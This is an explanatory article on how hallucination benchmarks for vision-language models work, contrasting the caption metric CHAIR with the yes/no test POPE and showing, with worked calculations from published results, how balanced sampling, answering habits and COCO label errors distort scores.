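# Why yes/no questions understate hallucination in vision-language models, and what counting questions reveal

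## What is a yes/no polling test for hallucination?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text, for example by describing a photograph or answering a question about it. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) describes the usual design, which has three parts. A vision encoder turns each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. A mapping network converts those lists into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then takes in the converted patches, followed by the user's text, and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token based on everything before it.

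Object hallucination is an error in which a model reports an object that is not in the image. In the extreme case, the model ignores the picture and describes things in an empty image. More often, its answer is mostly right but includes one object that isn't there. Standard training rewards the model for predicting the next token of a reference answer. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki point out that nothing in that objective directly protects the image information as it passes through the language model and mixes with the text.

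The problem is older than today's models. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. One captioning system, Neural Baby Talk, described her as sitting on a bench, but there is no bench. Another, TopDown, correctly wrote only that a woman is talking on a cell phone. The false caption scored 0.87 and the true one 0.54 on CIDEr, a standard measure that compares a caption's wording with captions written by people. Benches and seated women often appear together in captions, and a measure of wording rewards that pairing.

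### COCO and the caption metric CHAIR

Catching the bench requires an independent record of what is in the picture. Most of this field uses COCO, a collection of 328,000 photographs of common objects in ordinary, cluttered scenes, which Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) presented in *Microsoft COCO*. An image contains on average 3.5 kinds of object and 7.7 individual objects. Paid crowd workers labelled the images in stages. Eight workers marked which kinds of object each image contained, and a label chosen by even one of them went on to the next stage, where false labels could be removed. Workers then marked the individual objects and traced their outlines. Each image also has five captions written by people.

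Lin and colleagues planned 91 object classes for COCO and released 80. The eleven they left out are everyday things, including mirrors, windows, doors, plates and desks, as well as hats, shoes and eyeglasses, which were too numerous to outline. After ten to fifteen objects of one class in an image, workers marked the rest as a "crowd" without separating them, so COCO has no exact count of the people in a packed grandstand or the bananas in a truckload.

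Rohrbach and colleagues built their metric, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), on these labels. A program splits a caption into words, makes each word singular, and looks it up in a list of synonyms, so that "player" counts as a person. It handles two-word names separately so that a hot dog doesn't count as a dog. An object in the caption counts as real if it appears in either the image's COCO labels or its human captions. With either source alone, CHAIR reported too many hallucinations. COCO labels only dining tables, while people also write "table" about coffee tables and side tables, and human captions leave out many labeled objects.

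The metric has two versions, one per object and one per sentence:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{number of hallucinated objects}}{\text{number of all objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{number of sentences with a hallucinated object}}{\text{number of all sentences}}$$

Lower scores are better on both metrics. The caption with the bench mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench, and one of the three is false, so its CHAIR$_i$ is 0.33. Its CHAIR$_s$ is 1.00 because its only sentence contains a hallucination. If the caption had instead given the woman a nonexistent hat, both scores would have been zero, because hats are not among the 80 classes.

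Rohrbach and colleagues compared captioning systems and found that 7.4% to 17.7% of each system's captions on the main test set contained an invented object. For nearly every system, the most common invented object was a dining table, often mentioned after the words "sitting" or "top". They also found that training a system to score well on the usual caption measures could make it invent objects more often. When TopDown was trained directly for a high CIDEr score, its score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, and the share of its captions with an invented object rose from 8.4% to 13.6%.

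### Why Li and colleagues gave up on scoring captions

Systems in 2018 wrote one short sentence per image, but by 2023 vision-language models were writing paragraphs whose style depended on the prompt. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied CHAIR to five newly released models on 2,000 COCO images. They asked each model to generate a short caption and to provide a brief description, two requests that mean nearly the same thing. The figures below are CHAIR$_i$ in percent.

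| Model | Short caption | Brief description | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 14.8 | 30.2 | 35.8, then 98.5 |
| LLaVA | 10.5 | 18.8 | 64.3, then 90.7 |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.1 | 18.2 | 11.6, then 45.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 6.7 | 9.2 | 24.7, then 116.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 2.6 | 2.5 | 8.5, then 7.5 |

By this measure, most of these models hallucinated more than the smaller models that came before them. With the short-caption request, 32.7% of LLaVA's captions contained an invented object, compared with 13.0% for an older model called OSCAR. But the table also shows that CHAIR scores depend on how the request is worded. Changing a few words doubled mPLUG-Owl's score and reversed the ranking of LLaVA and MultiModal-GPT.

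Caption length probably explains a large part of this. InstructBLIP has by far the best scores, but its captions are about eight words long, which leaves little room for inventing anything. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) warns that a model can get a low CHAIR score by writing cautious captions that omit many real objects, and recommends reporting a second figure that penalises omissions.

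Li and colleagues had two further complaints about CHAIR. It relies on hand-made rules for finding objects in text, and nobody had adapted those rules to the way the new models write, so it would misclassify some mentions. It also needs images that people have already labelled. Their replacement doesn't use captions. It asks the model a yes/no question about one object at a time, such as "Is there a chair in the image?"

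### How POPE works

The test is called POPE, for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. Li and colleagues randomly selected 500 images from COCO's validation set, each with more than three labelled objects. For each image they wrote six questions asking whether an object is present, three about objects in the image and three about absent ones. For one image in their published files, the questions include "Is there a person in the image?" (correct answer yes) and "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" (correct answer no).

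Picking the three present objects is simple, because the labels list them. The design work went into the absent ones, which POPE selects in three different ways:

- **Random.** Any of the object classes that the image lacks.
- **Popular.** The three classes that are most frequent in the dataset as a whole and missing from this image.
- **Adversarial.** The three missing classes that most often appear alongside the objects in this image. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, give the example of asking about skis in a snowboarding scene.

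According to *ESC* (2026), each setting has 500 × 6 = 3,000 questions, for a total of 9,000. Half of the correct answers are yes and half are no.

Li and colleagues based the popular and adversarial settings on a pattern in the objects that models hallucinated in captions. In four of the five models, roughly half of the hallucinated objects in an image belonged to the ten most frequent COCO classes. In images with a dining table, more than half belonged to the ten classes that most often accompany dining tables. They attribute this to developers training the models on image instructions derived mostly from COCO, which taught the models which objects are common and which appear together. A question about a random absent object, such as a giraffe in a kitchen, is then very easy to answer correctly. The adversarial questions target the absent objects for which a model relying on these patterns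 is most likely to answer yes.

### From answers to scores

Every answer falls into one of four categories. The counts here come from Jayakumar and Thilak, who used the adversarial setting to test LLaVA-1.5-7B, a successor to the LLaVA model in the table above.

| | Model answers yes | Model answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Object present (1,500 questions) | 1,174 hits | 326 misses |
| Object absent (1,500 questions) | 182 false yeses | 1,318 correct noes |

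Precision is the share of reported objects that are real. The model answered yes 1,174 + 182 = 1,356 times and was right 1,174 times:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1174}{1356} = 86.6\%$$

Recall is the share of real objects that the model reports:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1174}{1500} = 78.3\%$$

A model can buy one of these with the other. If it says yes only when the evidence is overwhelming, precision goes up and recall goes down. F1, the headline figure for POPE, is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower one:

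$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 1174}{2 \times 1174 + 182 + 326} = 82.2\%$$

Many papers also report accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly. Here it is 2,492 out of 3,000, or 83.1%.

The yes-rate is the share of all questions that the model answers with yes, whether or not yes is correct. Here it is 1,356 out of 3,000, or 45.2%. A perfect model would answer yes to 50% of the questions, so this one leans slightly towards no, and its misses outnumber its false yeses.

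A model that answers yes to every question has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%. A model with an F1 in the high sixties on POPE may therefore have no ability to tell present objects from absent ones, and the quickest way to check is to look at its yes-rate.

Presence questions need nothing beyond these figures. When the answer is a number, there is also the size of the error to consider, and the usual measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the stated number $\hat{y}$ and the true number $y$ over $n$ questions:

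$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_j - y_j|$$

Suppose three photographs show 2, 4 and 9 dogs, and a model answers 2, 5 and 6. The errors are 0, 1 and 3, so the mean absolute error is 4/3, or about 1.3 dogs. One of the three answers is exactly right. Mean absolute error ignores direction, so the extra dog in the second photograph and the missing dogs in the third add up rather than cancel out.

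### The scores of 2023

InstructBLIP had the highest F1 in the first POPE results from Li and colleagues, scoring 89.3 in the random setting, 83.5 in the popular setting and 78.5 in the adversarial setting. From the random to the adversarial setting, its recall barely changed (93.9 to 93.3), but its precision fell from 85.1 to 67.7, so nearly all of the decline came from answering yes about absent objects that would have suited the scene. MiniGPT-4 came second, with its F1 falling from 78.9 to 71.4.

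The other three models scored between 66.7 and 68.7 in every setting, at or barely above the score for answering yes to every question. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl answered yes to at least 95% of the questions, and MultiModal-GPT answered yes to all of them in the popular and adversarial settings. The three models had ranked differently when judged by their captions, but POPE mostly showed that they rarely answered no, perhaps because they could not.

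The best-known argument for POPE is that its scores are stable when the prompt is reworded. Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four wordings of the presence question, such as "Can you see a…" and "Does the image contain a…", and four wordings of the caption request. Across the caption requests, the CHAIR$_i$ score ranged from 10.5 to 18.8, with a mean of 13.9 and a standard deviation of 3.2. Across the presence questions, the POPE F1 score averaged 67.4, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

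The first half of that comparison is a fair criticism of CHAIR. The second half is much weaker than it looks because the published comparison covers only LLaVA, which was a poor choice of model. A model that says yes to almost every question will score about 66.7 under any wording that keeps it saying yes, and two of the four wordings gave 66.7 and 66.8. Rewording the questions for InstructBLIP, which did distinguish present objects from absent ones, would have properly tested stability.

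POPE's other advantages hold up better. A program can mark a yes or a no far more easily than it can find every object in a paragraph, and a model can't raise its score by writing less. POPE also works on unlabelled photographs, because an automatic segmentation tool can list the objects. When Li and colleagues tried this on COCO images with SEEM, the three models they tested ranked in the same order, but the scores changed. MiniGPT-4's adversarial F1 fell from 71.4 to 62.7, which they attribute to SEEM's more detailed labels. They also compared two models' answers with the captions those models wrote and reported close agreement.

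### POPE in 2026

POPE was meant to replace CHAIR, but three years later both are still the default tests for object hallucination. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field from May, finds that no single measure of faithfulness to the image has become standard and that current practice is to report CHAIR and POPE together with more specific tests. *SDCD* (2026) treats POPE as its "core benchmark". *Beyond Logits* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a paper at one of the main machine-learning conferences, uses both tests to measure whether its method reduces hallucination. In November, *VIGOR* (2026) applied both to diffusion language models, a newer type that fills in its answer block by block instead of strictly from left to right.

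A later version of the test, in *Mask What Matters* (2026), is larger, with 27,000 questions, because it adds images from two other datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA. It also uses corrected labels for the COCO part.

Much of the 2026 literature on POPE scores is about repairing old models. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026), also from November, reports average F1 scores for its method of 87.7 on LLaVA-1.5 and 85.6 on InstructBLIP, both of which date from 2023. Scores for somewhat newer models vary widely. *DEEPO* (2026) lists 86.9 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, 81.3 for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 69.8 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) still reports POPE but notes that scores have begun to saturate for the best models. Alongside it, the paper prioritizes AMBER, a benchmark that checks free-form descriptions against detailed labels.

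Li and colleagues restricted POPE to whether an object is present, and explicitly left errors of number, attribute and position for future work. Better models would not remove this limit, because the correct answer to "Is there a dog in the image?" is "yes" whether the image shows one dog or six. A model that mistakes one dog for six is still marked correct.

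## How can a high yes/no score hide many false objects?

A POPE score depends heavily on which absent objects are in the questions. A typical COCO photograph contains about three of the 80 object classes, which leaves about 77 absent. Each POPE setting has questions about three present and three absent objects per image, so it covers most of the objects for which yes is correct but only about 4% of those for which yes is false.

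### One model, two scores

Take images with 3 of the 80 classes present, and a model that answers yes to 90% of questions about present objects and to 3% of questions about absent ones. Its average results per image are:

| | 3 present, 3 absent | 3 present, 77 absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Misses | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| False yeses | 0.09 | 2.31 |
| Precision | 96.8% | 53.9% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 90.0% |
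| F1 | 93.3% | 67.4% |

The model is the same in both columns, and its recall doesn't change because all the extra questions are about absent objects. With six questions per image, about one in 31 of its yes answers is false, compared with nearly half with 80 questions.

The general formula needs three quantities. Let $r$ be recall, $f$ the false-yes rate (the share of questions about absent objects that the model answers with yes), and $\pi$ the share of all questions that concern a present object. Then:

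$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The ratio of true yeses to false ones is easier to interpret:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{r}{f}$$

The factor $r/f$ describes the model, while the other factor depends on the choice of questions. That second factor is 1 in a balanced test and 3/77 when the questions cover the full list of COCO classes. The example model has $r/f = 30$, so it gives 30 correct yes answers for every false one in the balanced test, but only 1.2 over the full list.

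Smaller changes in the mix of present and absent objects also affect precision. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (September 2026) uses POPE's mix of three present and three absent objects per image, but on a second dataset, Pascal VOC, it uses one present and three absent. With no change in its behaviour, the example model would have a precision of 97% on the first mix and 91% on the second.

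Li and colleagues chose the one-to-one ratio to balance yes and no answers. If the questions covered all 80 classes, a model that always said no would be right 96% of the time, and accuracy would be nearly useless. F1 doesn't have this problem, since a model that never says yes has zero recall. The balanced ratio therefore keeps accuracy useful but makes precision look high.

### Asking about every class

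In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) removed the sampling. They asked each model about all 80 classes for each of the 5,000 images in COCO's 2017 validation set, 400,000 questions in total. They call this version POPE-Complete, or POPE-C. The three POPE settings together cover at most 12 of the 80 classes per image, or 15%, and only for 500 images.

Precision and F1 fell for all eleven models. The detailed results cover two versions of LLaVA, along with a retrained copy of the older one:

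| Model | POPE precision | POPE recall | POPE F1 | POPE-C precision | POPE-C recall | POPE-C F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.9 | 90.8 | 86.1 | 58.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 |
| LLaVA-1.3 | 58.0 | 98.4 | 73.0 | 7.7 | 99.2 | 14.3 |
| LLaVA-1.3, retrained | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.8 | 13.8 | 50.4 | 21.7 |

Any model that sometimes says yes to an absent object will get a lower F1 on POPE-C than on POPE because of how F1 is calculated, so the drop alone is not evidence of anything new about the model. The floor also drops, since answering yes to every question gives an F1 of 66.7 on POPE and about 7 on POPE-C.

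On POPE, LLaVA-1.3 is 13 points behind LLaVA-1.5, but on POPE-C it is 55 points behind, and about twelve of every thirteen of its yeses are false. The most worrying case is the retrained copy, which Kaul and colleagues trained to begin by listing present and absent objects, with rough locations for the present ones. Its precision on POPE was slightly higher than that of LLaVA-1.5, but on POPE-C only about one in seven of its yeses was true, compared with more than half for LLaVA-1.5. This may be because the absent objects in its training lists were mostly ones that often accompany the present objects, and POPE's adversarial questions are chosen the same way. The model may have learned to say no mainly to absent objects of that kind.

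Kaul and colleagues also applied POPE's sampling to free-form descriptions. Their main benchmark uses language models to check each description against all 80 classes, and its score is F0.5, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight. When they restricted the check to POPE's sample of images and classes, the score rose by an average of 12.3 points according to the paper's main text, or 10.9 according to its supplementary table. The increase ranged from 5.4 points for MiniGPT-4 to 27.7 for Otter-Image. This comparison isolates the effect of sampling, because only the selection of images and objects changed and the models' behaviour stayed the same. Recall moved by less than four points for every model, so nearly all of the increase came from precision.

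### Exhaustive polling of newer models

Polling every class takes many questions per image, which is probably why few researchers do it. In *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?*, Xie, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did it to find out whether a model could replace the people who label images. They asked two sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model, about every class in two datasets, COCO and Objects365. An average image contains 2.9 of COCO's 80 classes and 6.3 of the 251 classes in their version of Objects365.

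They report precision and recall pooled over all questions, so the number of false yeses per image follows directly. If an average image contains $k$ of the classes,

$$\text{false yeses per image} = k \times r \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

The first three columns of figures below are published results, and the others are calculated from them. The last column shows the F1 each model would get if every present object were paired with one randomly chosen absent object.

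| Model and dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | False yeses per image | False-yes rate | F1 if balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, COCO | 75.8 | 91.7 | 83.0 | 0.85 | 1.1% | 95 |
| 30B, COCO | 77.1 | 90.8 | 83.4 | 0.78 | 1.0% | 95 |
| 8B, Objects365 | 45.6 | 79.6 | 58.0 | 6.0 | 2.4% | 87 |
| 30B, Objects365 | 53.6 | 73.5 | 62.0 | 4.0 | 1.6% | 84 |

On Objects365, the smaller model correctly answers "no" for more than 97% of absent objects, but it still reports six false objects per image because each image has about 245 absent classes to ask about.

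Some of those six are probably not hallucinations. Objects365 uses "mask" to mean a face mask and "marker" to mean a marker pen, and a model that takes the words more broadly will say yes too often. The human labels also contain mistakes. For many Objects365 classes, image classifiers trained on Qwen3-VL's labels outperformed those trained on the human labels. A refined procedure that first picks likely candidates and then asks about them under clearer names reduced the 8B model's false objects to about 2.6 per image, but it also lowered recall to 70.8%.

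### Harder questions, but fewer of them

Models are more likely to say yes to some absent objects than to others, but the calculations so far treat all absent objects alike. POPE's popular and adversarial settings target the objects more likely to draw a false yes, which complicates the claim by Kaul and colleagues that POPE severely underestimates false yeses.

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) reports the raw answer counts of 17 open models, which we can use to calculate the false-yes rate in each setting. For every model, the rate is 3.7 to 9.3 times as high in the adversarial setting as in the random setting. The random setting draws evenly from all the absent classes, so its rate is also an estimate for the full list. The last column below uses this estimate to project each model's F1 over all 80 classes, assuming 2.9 present classes per image.

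| Model | False yes, random | False yes, popular | False yes, adversarial | F1, random setting | Projected F1, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 4.0% | 15.3% | 24.1% | 94.7 | 62 |
| Ovis2-8B | 1.5% | 4.9% | 8.8% | 91.7 | 76 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 4.0% | 9.6% | 16.9% | 91.6 | 60 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 0.8% | 4.5% | 7.5% | 90.4 | 81 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 1.3% | 4.5% | 6.9% | 89.3 | 75 |

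Balanced sampling can therefore change which model looks better. InternVL2.5-26B has the highest F1 of all 17 models in the random setting, and InternVL2.5-78B comes twelfth. In the projection, the 78B model is 19 points ahead. It answers yes for fewer of the present objects (83% against 93%), but also for only a fifth as many absent ones. That second difference has little effect on the score when only half of the questions are about absent objects.

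These projections are rough. The 78B model's rate is based on 12 false yeses in 1,500 questions, and some of those may be correct answers to mislabelled questions. When Neuhaus and Hein checked the random setting's absent objects by hand, 0.3% were present and another 1.3% were ambiguous. Over 77 absent classes, that is about 0.2 wrong labels and 1.0 ambiguous ones per image. Qwen3-VL's roughly 0.8 false objects per COCO image are within that range, so exhaustive polling on COCO may be close to the point where its results reflect labelling errors as much as the model's errors.

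For LLaVA-1.5, the results from Kaul and colleagues allow a direct comparison of errors per question and errors per image. On POPE's balanced questions, a precision of 81.9% and a recall of 90.8% imply a false-yes rate of

$$f = 0.908 \times \frac{18.1}{81.9} \approx 20\%$$

or 0.6 false yeses for every three absent objects. On POPE-C, with 2.9 present classes per image, the figures imply

$$2.9 \times 0.857 \times \frac{41.3}{58.7} \approx 1.75 \text{ false yeses per image}$$

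which is about 2.3% of the 77 absent classes. **POPE thus overstates LLaVA-1.5's error rate per question about ninefold, and finds only about a third of its false objects per image.**

This estimate assumes that the published figures are pooled over all questions. Kaul and colleagues say which of their free-form scores are pooled and which are averaged by class, but not which method they used for POPE and POPE-C. The change in recall suggests that the two tests differ in more than the number of absent objects. Extra questions about absent objects can't affect recall, yet recall drops from 90.8% to 85.7% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 82.5% to 50.4% for the retrained LLaVA-1.3. Averaging by class could explain the drop, and so could the different images.

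The choice between pooled and class-averaged precision probably doesn't change the conclusion. In the free-form results on COCO, where both are available, they differ by 1.8 points for LLaVA-1.5 and by at most 11 points for any model. Moving the POPE-C precision by 11 points in either direction gives between 1.1 and 2.7 false objects per image, still well above 0.6. Using the original COCO paper's figure of 3.5 classes per image instead of 2.9 gives 2.1 false objects per image.

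LLaVA-1.5's free-form descriptions show the same pattern, and those figures are definitely pooled. The descriptions mention about 15% of the absent objects in a POPE-style sample, which is 0.4 false objects per image. They mention only about 1% of all absent objects, but that is 0.8 per image.

### Does searching for harder objects help?

One response to POPE's small sample is to choose the absent objects more cleverly. This finds some errors that POPE misses, because models also invent less common objects. In the captions Li and colleagues examined, between a quarter and a third of the invented objects fell outside the 30 most frequent COCO classes, which are the only ones POPE's popular setting covers.

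*What Makes "Good" Distractors for Object Hallucination Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark called HOPE. The researchers asked about six present and six absent objects in each of 2,000 Objects365 images. When they chose the absent objects as POPE's adversarial setting does, LLaVA-NeXT-8B had a precision of 81.9%. Precision fell to 71.5% when they instead used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to pick the absent objects that best matched each picture. Both tests have the same balance of present and absent objects, so the drop reflects a difference in difficulty.

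Their hardest setting combines three ways of choosing absent objects, and there LLaVA-NeXT-8B's precision drops to 54.5%. They take this as evidence that the three methods find different weaknesses. But combining the methods also raises the number of absent objects, apparently to about 18 for every six present ones. The model's false-yes rates under the separate methods work out to 17%, 24% and 31%. With three times as many absent objects as present ones, those rates would give a precision of 52%, slightly below the actual result. The new mix of questions would therefore produce the extra drop in the combined setting even if no individual question became harder.

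*DASH* (2025) searches for difficult images instead. It collects pictures that trigger false yeses in several models, and two people check that the object is absent. It then adds an equal number of pictures that contain the object. This kind of test is good for exposing errors a model can make, but its score doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use, because the images were selected for causing them.

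### Which number matters to a user?

On their project page, Kaul and colleagues object to yes/no tests because "Nobody uses them this way in real life." The same objection applies to POPE-C, since no ordinary user asks 80 questions about one photograph.

Someone who asks a single question usually has a reason to think the object might be there. A blind person in a waiting room may ask whether there is a chair, but is unlikely to ask about a giraffe. The chance that the object is present may then be fairly close to one half, and if it is absent, it is still plausible in the scene. POPE's adversarial setting approximates this situation reasonably well, so its false-yes rate is more useful to such a user than the much lower average over all absent classes.

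Searching a photo collection is different because most of the photographs don't contain the object. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs contain an umbrella, and the example model from the start of this section looks for them. It finds 90 of the 100 but also says yes to 3% of the other 9,900, which adds 297 false results. Only 23% of the photographs it returns contain an umbrella, whereas a user relying on the balanced test would expect 97%. Automatic tagging, the task that Xie and colleagues set for Qwen3-VL, has the same problem for every tag in the vocabulary, and what matters there is the number of false objects per image.

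Neither use requires a new benchmark if papers publish enough detail. From precision and recall $r$ on a balanced test, a reader can calculate the false-yes rate as $f = r(1-\text{precision})/\text{precision}$ and then work out precision for any other mix of questions. *Beyond Logits* makes this possible because it covers all three POPE settings and uses precision and recall as well as F1. The random setting is the right one for searching and tagging, because the other two overstate the error rate on a typical absent object. An F1 averaged over the three settings is not enough, because a cautious model and one that says yes too readily can have the same average.

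## How far do answering habits, wrong labels and answer parsing distort the score, and can better questions repair it?

The corrections for question balance use each published precision and recall as reported. But a POPE score also depends on how readily the model answers yes, whether COCO's labels are right, and how a program converts the model's text into a yes or a no. Any of these can move the score by several points without any change in the model's ability to recognize objects.

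### The habit of saying yes

The crudest problem is a model that says yes whatever the picture shows. Three of the five models in the first POPE results came close to this. Pham and Schott (2024), in *H-POPE*, found that one of them, mPLUG-Owl, answered yes to 92% or 93% of their presence questions, although half of the objects were absent.

Newer models are less extreme, and their habits are harder to pin down. Jayakumar and Thilak measured a yes-rate of 41% to 45% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, depending on the POPE setting. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, ran the same model on the same benchmark and got 50% to 58%. On a balanced test, accuracy and yes-rate are enough to recover the other figures:

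$$r = \text{accuracy} + \text{yes-rate} - 50\%, \qquad f = \text{yes-rate} - \text{accuracy} + 50\%$$

where $r$ is recall and $f$ is the false-yes rate. In the adversarial setting, this gives:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, adversarial | Jayakumar and Thilak | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-rate | 45.2% | 57.9% |
| Recall | 78.3% | 90.1% |
| False-yes rate | 12.1% | 25.7% |
| Accuracy | 83.1% | 82.2% |
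| F1 | 82.2% | 83.5% |

In the second column the model reports more than twice as many absent objects, yet its F1 is higher. The reason is easy to see once F1 on a balanced test is written in terms of the two rates:

$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

If a model starts saying yes more often and gains one hit for every new false yes, its accuracy stays the same but its F1 always rises. Starting from the first column, F1 rises even with up to about 1.4 new false yeses per extra hit. A lean towards yes therefore makes a model look better on F1, POPE's headline figure, and a lean towards no makes it look worse.

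Neither paper explains why the two yes-rates differ. Jayakumar and Thilak ran a compressed copy of the model, with each weight stored in 4 bits, and the prompts may also have differed. The yes-rate seems to depend on the set-up as well as the model.

The wording of a question can greatly change how often a model says yes. *DASH* took images that had already drawn false yeses from a model and asked about the absent object in eleven ways. Two versions of LLaVA-NeXT said yes about 80% of the time, with a spread of roughly 7 points between wordings. PaliGemma averaged 72% with a spread of 19 points, and it said yes only 31% of the time when the question resembled those in its training. The images were chosen to mislead, so the effect on POPE is probably smaller. Still, this is a better test of rewording than the one Li and colleagues published for the original LLaVA, because that model said yes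 to nearly everything.

How often a model says yes also depends on the kind of question. mPLUG-Owl said yes to over 90% of presence questions, but to only 38% to 45% of questions about an object's colour, material or shape. LLaVA-1.5-7B, by contrast, said yes 95% of the time when Chan and colleagues tested it on Winoground. In that test, the model must say whether a caption fits a picture, and the right and wrong captions contain the same words in a different order.

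Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that five language models tested without images tended to answer no. People tend to agree with survey questions, so models trained on human text might have been expected to do the same. Braun gave the models legal texts and compared neutral questions ("valid or void?") with yes/no versions ("is this clause valid?"). In English, the yes/no version raised the number of answers that rejected the first option by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models also leaned towards no when asked whether they disagreed, although a no then means agreement. The study didn't test questions about images, and German and Polish showed no clear pattern, but the result is evidence against assuming that every language model tends to say yes.

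### What makes a model say yes?

Chan and colleagues traced part of LLaVA-1.5-7B's habit to its attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. A large share of attention goes to the opening tokens and standing instructions, which come before the image and carry no information about it. In the last eight of the model's 32 layers, they divided that share between the image and the question instead.

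In POPE's adversarial setting, the yes-rate fell from 57.9% to 45.5% and accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1%. In the random setting, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.7%. The difference follows from the formulas above. Recall dropped from 90% to 81% in both settings, while the false-yes rate dropped from 26% to 10% in the adversarial setting and from 9% to 3% in the random one. The change made the model less likely to say yes, which raises accuracy only where false yeses are common.

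On HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions that includes optical illusions, moving the spare attention to the image alone raised the model's accuracy from 45.6% to 51.5%, while moving it to the question alone raised accuracy to 58.0%. The results fit poorly with the popular explanation that models hallucinate because they pay too little attention to the image. Most of these experiments used LLaVA models, so the cause may differ in other models.

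### Pairs with opposite answers

The obvious repair is to pair each question whose answer is yes with one whose answer is no, and give credit only when the model gets both right. A model that always says yes would answer half the questions correctly but earn no credit.

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 53.4% of the Winoground questions correctly but got both questions right in only 7.4% of the pairs. If $a$ is the accuracy on single questions and $p$ the share of pairs with both answers right, the share with both wrong is $1 + p - 2a$, or about 0.6%. The remaining 92% have one right and one wrong answer, so the model gave the same answer to both questions, almost always yes. On NaturalBench, which tests one caption against two similar images, it did this for 77% of the pairs.

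After the attention change, the model's share of correct pairs rose to 19.5% on Winoground and from 21.6% to 34.6% on NaturalBench. It still failed most pairs, but it had evidently extracted somewhat more information from these pictures than its "yes" answers showed.

Another kind of pair keeps the image and negates the statement. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses such pairs in three tests from cognitive psychology, about remembered shapes, remembered maps and cubes seen from different sides. Each item has a statement that two things match, a statement that they differ, and the same two statements with the order swapped. A model that gives the same answer to "match" and "differ" contradicts itself. Random guessing would produce contradictions in 50% of pairs, and always giving the same answer would produce them in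 100%.

Averaged over the three tests, GPT-5.5 contradicted itself in 7.5% of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7.6%, although Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 16.7% on the cubes. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 87% of pairs, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B in all of them. Answering yes or no regardless of the question is therefore no longer a general problem among the best models, at least on drawings like these. The rates may be different for objects in photographs.

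Consistency is also much easier to achieve than accuracy. GPT-5.5 contradicted itself in fewer than 5% of the cube pairs, but it got all four statements right for only 57% of the cubes. Guessing once per cube and answering all four statements to match that guess would score 50%. Negated pairs can expose an answering habit, but passing them is weak evidence that the model sees the object.

### Wrong labels

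The answer key is a second problem. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine the objects in all 500 POPE images and agree on a label for each question.

| POPE's label | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random setting | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular setting | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial setting | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| No, all settings | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

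Most wrong "yes" labels come from lookalikes. COCO's labellers marked parsley on a plate as broccoli, a scooter as a motorcycle, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. Wrong "no" labels usually involve objects they overlooked, such as people behind glass or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

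When a "yes" label is wrong, POPE rewards the error it is supposed to catch. It marks a model correct for mistaking the parsley for broccoli and wrong for saying there is no broccoli. The three settings share the same 1,500 questions labelled "yes", so each has the same 139 or so wrong "yes" labels.

In the published counts, correcting the labels raises InternVL2.5-26B's false yeses in the random setting from 60 to 111, so at least 51 of its original hits were for objects that weren't there. For the more cautious InternVL2.5-78B, false yeses rise from 12 to 33, but misses fall from 254 to 69. Most of the misses POPE originally recorded for the larger model were either correct noes or answers to ambiguous questions.

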